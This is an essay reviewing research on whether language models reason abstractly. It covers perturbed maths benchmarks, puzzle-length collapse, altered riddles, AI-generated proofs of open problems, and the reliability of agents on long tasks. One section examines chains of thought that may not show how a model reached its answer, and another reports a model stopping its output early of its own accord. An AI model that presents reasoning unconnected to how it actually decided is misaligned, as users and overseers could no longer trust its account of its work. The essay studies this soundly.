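A model can solve a new problem because it has learned a rule or because the problem resembles thousands in its training data. One way to tell which is to change the problem but keep the rule that solves it. A pupil who can add up a shopping bill should still get it right if the shopper's name or the prices change, if the question mentions the weather, or if the list grows from three items to thirty.

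These changes differ in how much difficulty they add. Changing a name adds no work, so if it causes errors, the solver was probably not just applying a rule. Larger numbers and longer lists give both people and machines more chances to make mistakes. An irrelevant sentence tests whether the solver can pick out the relevant facts, which it must do before applying any rule.

Scores also vary by chance. A model that solves 90 per cent of a certain kind of problem will usually score between 84 and 96 on a set of 100. Even a real drop from 90 to 80 per cent doesn't show how the model solves the problems it still gets right.

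### School problems with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems, into templates with variables for the names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models. Most models did better on the original questions than on the new versions, perhaps because the originals had leaked into their training data. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

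They also made the questions longer. In one, a phone call costs 60 cents a minute for ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. An extra clause lowers the rate to 30 cents after 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. Another takes 25 per cent off any bill over $10, which makes it $18. A separate set of questions added a statement that sounds relevant but changes nothing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models:

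| Model | Original | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. The middle columns only weakly support this conclusion. The extra clauses require extra steps, so accuracy should drop somewhat, and the accuracy of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, barely dropped.

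The drop from new names and numbers is also statistically doubtful. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested it by treating each model's score on the original questions as exact, although that score comes from only 100 questions. In an appendix, they accept that the drops are not significant under a test their critics proposed, which allows for this uncertainty. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found a significant effect in only eight. The new versions also tended to contain larger whole numbers, which partly or fully explained the decline in several cases. Causes of the remaining failures included weak arithmetic and losing track of which number belonged to which variable. Only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns.

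The irrelevant statements caused much larger drops. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Another question gave the current prices of school supplies and mentioned that they had been 10 per cent lower last year. The total was $291, but o1-preview took off 10 per cent and answered $261.90. Several models improved little when shown eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant statement.

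Some of these questions are less clear than the one about kiwis. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, but a person might reasonably assume it matters. Testing children on the same questions would show how much of the drop comes from confusing wording.

### Four puzzles of adjustable length

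A rule should also work on longer versions of a problem. Also at Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested this with four puzzles whose size they could control:

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Make n red and n blue checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 |
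| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

The Tower of Hanoi has a short general solution. To move n disks, a solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so three disks take 7 and ten take 1,023.

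Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with standard versions of the same models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode. They collected 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On easy puzzles, the standard models did as well or better and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on hard ones the accuracy of both kinds dropped to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

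The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, with most of their allowed length unused. This effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude often found the correct solution to an easy puzzle early in its chain of thought, then explored wrong ones. It found correct solutions to medium puzzles late and did not find any for hard puzzles.

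Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help the models with the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, although they then only had to follow instructions. Claude solved nearly all the five-disk towers, which take 31 moves, but failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples.

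### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment mostly written by the AI model Claude Opus, which blamed the design of the experiments. The original tests included river crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three. These are impossible to solve, so the models scored zero on them whatever they answered. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that a boat with k places can carry N pairs across only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1, so the limit for a boat with three places is five pairs.

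Lawsen also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions would not fit within the output limit, and that models cut their answers short on purpose. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But at about ten tokens per move, an eight-disk solution needs only around 2,550 tokens. After correcting an earlier calculation, Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit, and attributed it to models misjudging how much they could write.

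Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Four models did this with very high accuracy, though in few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data. The results show that the models could state the general method, whether recalled or worked out, but not that they could follow it move by move.

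In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and all towers of more than 12 disks. The collapse remained, since it had begun at smaller sizes. To test whether random choices were causing the errors, they also re-ran DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, so that it always chose the most probable token. Its accuracy collapsed at eight disks, one disk earlier than with random choices.

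As with long multiplication, compounding errors could still explain part of the collapse. A solver that gets each move right 99.5 per cent of the time would complete the seven-disk puzzle in 53 per cent of attempts, but the ten-disk puzzle in less than 1 per cent.

But a constant error rate does not fit the detailed results. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, out of 255. At that rate, Claude would fail about half of the five-disk puzzles, yet it solved nearly all of them. With ten disks it made more than 100 correct moves, but with 12 it failed before move 50. Either Claude worked less carefully on larger puzzles, as the shorter chains of thought suggest, or it already knew the solutions to small ones.

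The experiments are therefore good evidence that these models could not reliably carry out a method they could state. They are weaker evidence about later systems. Quanta Magazine notes that reasoning models were soon winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Two operations on strings of letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) at Arizona State University trained models from scratch on strings of letters, so they knew exactly which problems were new to the models. One operation, rotation, replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other, shifting, moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the models learned to write the intermediate string before the answer.

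The models solved every problem that used a pair of operations from their training. When they were trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, they were right 0.01 per cent of the time. For example, rotating ABCD twice gives NOPQ and then ABCD again. When this pair was new to them, the models wrote NOPQ correctly but then tended to apply a shift, as in a similar pair from training, and answered OPQN. Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often by adding or removing letters to get back to four. Zhao and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

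In the current version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and further trained two existing models with 8 and 14 billion. All showed similar trends, which partly answers the usual objection that results from tiny models are weak evidence about large ones.

Narrow training data are a more serious problem for Zhao and colleagues' conclusion than the size of the models. As in Lake and Baroni's "jump" experiment, such narrow training does little to make a model learn an operation in a form it can reuse anywhere. The models learned the missing pair quickly once examples of it were added, amounting to about 0.015 per cent of the data. Zhao and colleagues take this to show how much the models depend on similar examples, but such fast learning also suggests that the models could reuse much of what they had already learned.

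Their theorem limits the average test error to roughly the training error plus 2BΔ, where B is the largest possible loss and Δ measures the difference between the training and test distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. If the two distributions have no inputs in common, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. A model could do well or badly on the new inputs without contradicting the theorem, so it does not show that failure is inevitable either.

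### Riddles without the trick

In a traditional riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. If the riddle is changed so that he rides out on Monday, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, gave 30 such pairs to nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and tested 100 people on the same questions. Each person answered six. The percentages of correct answers were:

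| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, and about 91 per cent of their errors there came from looking for a trick, a habit that helps with genuine riddles. People tended to make the opposite mistake of taking genuine riddles literally.

To test whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 per cent of each genuine riddle and asked it to continue. Some models reproduced up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the genuine version and the less likely to solve the altered one. This is strong evidence that the models were partly responding to familiar wording.

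However, none of the models ran in reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation, whereas people had unlimited time and wrote their answers on paper. The study therefore compares the models' immediate answers with people's considered ones. The models also differed widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually interpreted the altered riddles literally, which was correct, and got 91 per cent of all the questions right, while DeepSeek-V3.1 got 58.5 per cent. Running the same questions in reasoning mode would show whether the models can overcome the habit when they can check their first answer before responding.

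### Which failures have faded

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews several hundred studies of reasoning errors in language models. It distinguishes failures that affect many tasks, failures confined to one field, and failures of robustness, in which a model solves a problem but not a slightly altered version. Such alterations include reordering the options in a multiple-choice question, rearranging the premises of an argument and renaming the variables in a program. The review also covers trouble with counting and a finding that models were better at the first digit of a product than at the last, although the last is easier to work out.

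The review is a useful catalogue, but it can't show how often current models fail, because its aim is to collect failures and most of its evidence comes from models released by early 2025. The researchers, from Caltech, Stanford and Carleton College, attribute many failures to the architecture of language models, but some of the remedies they list change only the training data.

More recent evidence suggests that the simplest failures have become less common in strong models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the questions contained distracting material. The stronger models handled most changes of wording and format. Some of this improvement may come from training on similar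 variations, because GSM-Symbolic's templates have been public since 2024.

Distraction remains a problem in less tidy settings. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) tested models that use software tools to carry out tasks, adding errors or irrelevant material to the user's requests and the tools' output. In most settings, reasoning models were less robust than models without a reasoning mode. They often failed to filter out the bad information and sometimes invented facts that made it seem sensible. It isn't surprising that success on school problems doesn't carry over to these tasks, since a school problem contains a few true sentences, whereas an agent has to decide which of its sources to believe.

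### Whether the written steps produce the answer

A model can write a chain of thought that appears to lead to its answer, yet reach that answer some other way. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Lanham and others corrupted or removed some of a model's written steps and found that the final answer often stayed the same.

Zhao and colleagues add an apparent example of their own. Models trained to rotate and then shift were tested on shifting and then rotating. Their written steps were always wrong, but their answers were always right. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model that kept to the old order would write the wrong intermediate string and still reach the right answer. Its answer would follow from its steps, and its mistake would be ignoring the order in the question. The result is therefore poor evidence that the written steps had no effect on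 the answer.

*Think Fast* (2026) reports that the best current models can reliably follow a chain of five or six lookups without writing anything. A model can therefore solve a short problem before it writes its first step, in which case the steps present an answer it has already reached. Extra text can also help without containing any reasoning. Repeating the question 50 times raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on causal questions by about 20 points, although it lowered the older Opus 4.1's by 8.5.

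Longer problems require more computation than a model can do in one pass, so the model must rely partly on its written steps to solve them. The results on medium-sized puzzles in Apple's study are consistent with this, since models that wrote chains of thought clearly did better on them. Researchers can test whether a particular step matters by changing it and checking whether the answer changes too.

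## What new mathematical results show

When researchers alter a familiar problem, it is hard to know how much of a model's answer came from memory. An open problem in mathematics removes most of that doubt, because nobody had written the answer down. Defenders of language models therefore argue as follows:

1. Models have produced correct proofs of statements that nobody had proved before.
2. Producing a correct new proof requires abstract reasoning.
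3. So these models reason abstractly, at least in mathematics.

### From olympiads to research problems

In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school pupils write full proofs for six new problems. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis acknowledged how difficult this was. Quanta Magazine quotes them as writing that even very successful scientists may mention such a medal on their CVs "all their lives". This is compatible with Marcus's view in 2026 that these systems still reason badly. Olympiad problems are new, but they require only school-level methods, and decades of similar problems have been published with solutions.

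FrontierMath Tier 4 is a harder set of 50 research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. The best score in July 2025 was about 5 per cent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set in September 2026. The correction makes the two scores less comparable, but it cannot explain most of the increase. The problems' writers already knew the answers, so the score does not show that a model can produce new mathematics.

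### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 unit apart. In a square grid, most points have four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2n pairs. But they have twelve neighbours at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes these distances 1 and raises the count to about 6n. By choosing better distances for larger grids, Erdős made the count grow slightly faster than any fixed multiple of n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0 the count eventually stays below n^(1+ε).

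On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved this conjecture. The model's proof constructs, for infinitely many n, sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, checked and simplified the argument. In outline, it goes like this:

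1. A grid point (a, b) corresponds to the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers, called Gaussian integers, can be added, multiplied and factorised much as whole numbers can.
2. The proof replaces them with richer number systems, in which each number has d different locations in the plane at once.
3. In the systems it uses, a number at distance 1 from the origin in one location is at distance 1 in all of them. A counting argument shows that there are many such numbers.
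4. Take all the numbers whose d locations lie within some fixed distance of the origin, and plot only the first location of each. Adding a number from step 3 to one that is not too near the edge gives another number in the set, exactly 1 away.
5. As d grows, the number of points and the average number of neighbours both grow exponentially. If there were 100^d points with 2^d neighbours each, n points would have about n^0.15 neighbours each, however large d became.

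The actual exponents are much smaller. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that the simplified proof gives δ ≈ 6 × 10⁻³⁸ and that Will Sawin soon raised this to 0.014114. The best known upper bound on the number of unit-distance pairs is still about n^(4/3).

Noga Alon, a leading expert in the field, wrote that the model had done what many excellent researchers had failed to do. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal, without hesitation.

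### What a proof checker settles

Most later claims rely on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. As SiliconANGLE (2026) explains, a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem. The Lean code may also prove the right statement differently from the written paper. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a Cambridge team found this mismatch between code and paper in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, but the team's leader thinks the code contains a valid solution.

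A proof can be correct without being new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions that were already in the literature. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results by Astra on problems that, according to the company, had seen no progress for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

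Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more controlled test. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and that he considered important and difficult. Five models each had one attempt to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, with a budget of $300 and no internet access. Astra solved two problems and the other models solved none. In further attempts, mostly with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. The table combines all of Astra's attempts.

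| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. The Lean requirement may cause the scores to understate mathematical ability, because formalising a proof can be a large project. The unit distance proof was 18 pages long, but a Lean version that also derived the background theory ran to 1.2 million lines. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

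That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the problems and supplied complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one that also undermined the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He is mainly concerned about the proofs without a Lean version. Their error rate is unknown, so the Lean-checked results are much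 better evidence for premise 1.

The most famous result came on 20 November, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, developed with Claude, of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof after running several independent checkers and confirmed that it proves the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", but the two worked together for months, so the proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than the unit distance result is.

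### New results without reasoning

Premise 1 is now well supported. Premise 2 is false as a general statement, because a computer can find a new result by brute force. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that at least five positive fifth powers are needed to sum to another fifth power. In 1966 a computer search found a counterexample, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, but people did not take this as evidence that the computer could reason.

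A search like this could not have disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how the count grows as n increases without limit, so checking any number of individual point sets would not refute it. The disproof required a general argument covering an infinite sequence of number systems. Counterexamples may still suit language models better than proofs do. Gowers remarked in August that the models' most notable results had tended to be examples or counterexamples (Tsai, 2026, *OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem*). But two months later, only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues.

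### Recombining known techniques

A critic can reply that the model only combined techniques from its training data. Alon and colleagues trace most of the ingredients to earlier work, including the 1960s theory that supplies the number systems. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, believes the same group would have found a counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking.

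Yet no one had found it in 80 years. Bloom explains that a mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture most experts believed, think other number systems were worth exploring, and know the relevant theory. Sawin points out that in any single number system, the natural generalisation of Erdős's grid gives only his original bound, so nothing suggests that a sequence of larger systems would help. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had tried and failed to build a counterexample from number systems of limited size.

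Human mathematicians also build new proofs mainly from known techniques. Chollet has more recently said that models lack this ability to recombine ideas in new situations. If the model successfully combined old ideas in a way no one had tried, it did what he doubted it could do, although one success does not show how often it can.

The objection is stronger against the claim that models can do every kind of mathematics. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. He guesses that the unit distance proof needs only a short list, starting with "look for a counterexample", and that some celebrated human proofs need much longer ones. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. A committee of physicists accepted the proof in November. Mint's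 *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques from the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten guesses that a solution to the other half of the problem is still far off, because there is no comparable work to build on.

The Riemann proof might show whether models can contribute deeper ideas, since many mathematicians expected any proof to need them. But the proof is 17 million lines long, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says it is too early to tell whether it contains such ideas.

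### Many attempts and a filter

Another objection is that a company can try thousands of problems and publish only the successes. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and obtained the 372 results from them, a rate of about 9 per cent. Wood points out that the unit distance result does not show how often models have claimed a proof and been wrong, and Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems on which its model failed.

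The success rate matters for judging how capable a model is, but a filter can only select from the proofs the model generates. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, with ten plausible options at each step and only one that works. Random choices would succeed about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so in practice a filter would have no correct proof to select. A model that chose correctly 90 per cent of the time would succeed about once in 200 attempts, and a filter could then pick out the correct proof.

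Epoch's repeated attempts are the best evidence that Astra's success on problem 74 was not luck. Astra solved it in all six attempts, which would have a probability of one in a million if its chance on each attempt were 10 per cent. Its ability was narrow, however, since it solved none of the remaining problems in 172 attempts. OpenAI says that nearly all the October results came from one agent working from one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The Navier–Stokes solution, by contrast, took about ten thousand agents working together for almost four days.

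A single attempt can include a lot of trial and error. Arul Shankar, one of the mathematicians who read the unit distance model's chain of thought, says that the model moved quickly through many ideas and then developed the crucial one methodically. But mathematicians also try and discard ideas, and recognising which one is worth pursuing is part of the reasoning. The model did this while writing, without a proof checker to select the idea.

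### Subjects without a proof checker

Mathematics is unusually well suited to training these systems because a proof is either correct or not. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* notes that checked proofs can serve as high-quality training data for the next model. This may explain why models became so good at mathematics, but it does not rule out that they are reasoning, since a student who learned from an answer key can still understand the method. Whether such a model also meets Chollet's acquisition standard is a separate question.

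The successes show that some models can build long, correct arguments about abstract objects and apply general methods to problems whose solutions were not in their training data. This is abstract reasoning by the behaviour standard, and it makes it very hard to defend the broad claim that a learned function can only repeat or slightly vary its examples. The results do not show that these models reason reliably on every problem, and the failures on altered riddles suggest that ability can be uneven even on easy problems.

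It is less clear how far the ability extends beyond mathematics. OpenAI says that the May model was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics, and expects its skills to help in biology, engineering and medicine. But a general-purpose model could still have been trained on a lot of mathematics. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

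In law or business strategy, an argument can look sound and be wrong, and there may be no quick way to find out. That makes good reasoning harder to reward in training and harder to measure afterwards. In the natural sciences, a model's reasoning can be tested in a way that is closer to checking a new proof. Researchers could ask a model to predict the outcome of an experiment that nobody has run and to explain its prediction, then run the experiment. A correct prediction could still come from faulty reasoning, so they would need to vary the conditions and check whether predictions based on the explanation were still correct.

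## What such systems can be trusted to do

Trusting a system with a task means relying on its answers without redoing the work. To do that, a user needs to know how often the system is right on similar problems and whether anyone would catch its mistakes. Evidence that the system can reason is not enough, because a model that proves new theorems may still get the user's problem wrong.

### Test scores and unfamiliar inputs

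An average test score predicts performance only on inputs from the same source as the test, in the same proportions. Suppose a system for tax questions is right 99 per cent of the time on ordinary questions and 40 per cent of the time on unusual ones. If 5 per cent of the test questions are unusual, it scores 96 per cent. An accountant who asks it unusual questions half the time will get right answers only about 70 per cent of the time, even though the test was fair.

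The accountant could protect herself if she could recognise questions unlike the training data, but this is often impossible. Developers seldom publish that data, and nobody can yet compute coverage for a large language model. She can't rely on how a question looks, either. Models got the altered riddles wrong because the riddles looked almost the same as famous ones, and a change of vocabulary can make a familiar problem unfamiliar. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4 solved up to 35.6 per cent of simple block-stacking problems. When the testers consistently replaced terms such as "blue block" with unrelated words, it solved none without a worked example and 2 per cent with one. GPT-4 dates from 2023, but a company that uses its own names for everything could have the same problem with a newer model.

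A wrong answer may look no different from a right one, because a model can write just as fluently when it has little relevant training data as when it has plenty. The model can also state how confident it is, but the same fitted function produces that statement, so it too may be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

### Strange intelligence

With people, one ability is usually evidence of others. Someone who can explain calculus can almost certainly count the chairs in a room. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability at some tasks with mistakes few people would make, sometimes within the same subject.

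Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss an image classifier that works well on ordinary photographs but fails after changes too small for people to see. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and others which suggest that the classifier is responding consistently to real features of the image that people cannot see. Critics have taken such failures as proof that the classifier understands nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

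They conclude that a bizarre failure does not disprove general intelligence, and that an excellent score on one kind of task does not establish broad ability. Both points seem right, but an intelligent system can still be unreliable. A system that diagnoses rare diseases brilliantly but occasionally misreads a decimal point may be highly intelligent, yet it should not set doses unsupervised. People have had a long time to learn to work around their own blind spots. Pilots, for example, train to trust their instruments over their sense of balance. Users lack that experience with a new model, so they have to test the exact task they want done, including the parts that seem too easy to test.

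### The arithmetic of long tasks

Small error rates compound over long tasks, as they do in long multiplication. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, 100 steps all succeed 37 per cent of the time at 99 per cent reliability per step, and about 90 per cent of the time at 99.9 per cent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around to find how many steps a system with reliability p per step can take before its chance of complete success falls to s:

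H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting a system's error rate per step to a tenth lets it manage tasks about ten times as long. An improvement in accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent does this, though it raises the score on a test of single steps by less than one percentage point.

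However, errors are often not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but in the main comparison, where models answered without writing out any reasoning, even the best fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. If it had stayed 99 per cent reliable at each turn, that would have taken about 69 turns.

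To find out why, the researchers edited the record of the models' earlier turns. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even when every earlier answer in the record was correct, and it fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. The wrong answers affected larger models no less than smaller ones, but had little effect on models that reasoned in writing before each answer. When the researchers asked for many steps in a single turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

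Self-correction can raise reliability, but only if the model leaves its correct work alone. A model that repairs nine in ten mistakes cuts an error rate of 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But if the same review also spoils 1 per cent of the correct steps, the error rate rises to about 1.1 per cent. The model then completes 100 steps without error only 33 per cent of the time, which is worse than with no review. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that asking models to reconsider can spoil correct answers, and recommends that evaluators count both repairs and spoiled answers.

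### Sixteen hours or three

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how reliably agents complete tasks of different lengths, where length is the time a task takes skilled people. It fits a curve to an agent's success rate at different task lengths and reports the length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR's figures from 2026 are at least 16 hours at 50 per cent success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 per cent. The first is a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

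An agent that fails half the time on two-day tasks is useful if its failures do little harm and are easy to spot. Where one failure in five is barely acceptable, the same model is limited to tasks of about three hours. Many jobs need 99 per cent reliability. If we treat the 16-hour figure for 50 per cent success as exact and extend the type of curve METR uses, the model reaches 90 per cent on tasks of about 70 minutes and 99 per cent on tasks of about four minutes. The last two figures are extrapolations, so they show only how quickly the usable task length shrinks as the required success rate rises. METR's success rates already count runs in which the agent fixes its own mistakes, so a further allowance for self-correction would count it twice.

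The philosopher Toby Ord proposed an explanation of these curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of human work, its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 80 per cent horizon is 32 per cent of its 50 per cent horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of about 20 and 55 minutes, comes close to this ratio. The ratio for Mythos Preview is at most 19 per cent. Ord has since concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the risk of failure probably falls during a task. If so, an agent that has worked well for an hour would deserve more trust in the next hour.

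Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves cannot support this conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10 per cent risk of failure per hour and the other half a 90 per cent risk. The overall success rate is 50 per cent for one-hour tasks, 41 per cent for two-hour tasks and 36.5 per cent for three-hour tasks. The risk never changes within any task, but it seems to drop from 50 per cent in the first hour to 18 per cent in the second and 11 per cent in the third, because a growing share of the successes at longer lengths comes from the low-risk tasks.

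Running the same task several times gives better evidence. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found evidence against the risk of failure staying level or falling during a task for five leading models in an older release. The finding depends on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, and in a newer release it also depends on how METR obtained the human task times. A good start is therefore weak grounds for leaving an agent unsupervised.

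Repeated runs also show that a model's failures tend to be concentrated in particular tasks. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which a model either always succeeded or always failed at the task in 83 per cent of the sets of runs. If errors were independent, the figure would have been about 60 per cent. A user who has seen a model succeed repeatedly at one task can therefore expect it to keep succeeding, but retrying a failed task is less likely to work than the average success rate suggests.

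### Moving trust to a checker

A user does not have to trust the system that produced an answer if something else can check it. A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs, and a test suite checks a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. A language model can also translate a problem into a list of exact conditions and leave the search for a solution to a solver, which is a conventional program. In each case, the user relies partly on the checker or solver instead of the model.

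The reliability of answers that pass a checker depends on how often the checker accepts wrong answers and how often the model is right. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones. If the model is right 60 per cent of the time, more than 99 per cent of the accepted answers are correct. If on harder problems the model is right only 1 per cent of the time, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. A checker that never accepts a wrong answer avoids this problem, which is why proof assistants are valuable for hard mathematics. Software tests can accept wrong programs, because they cover only the inputs someone thought to include and a program can pass by handling just those.

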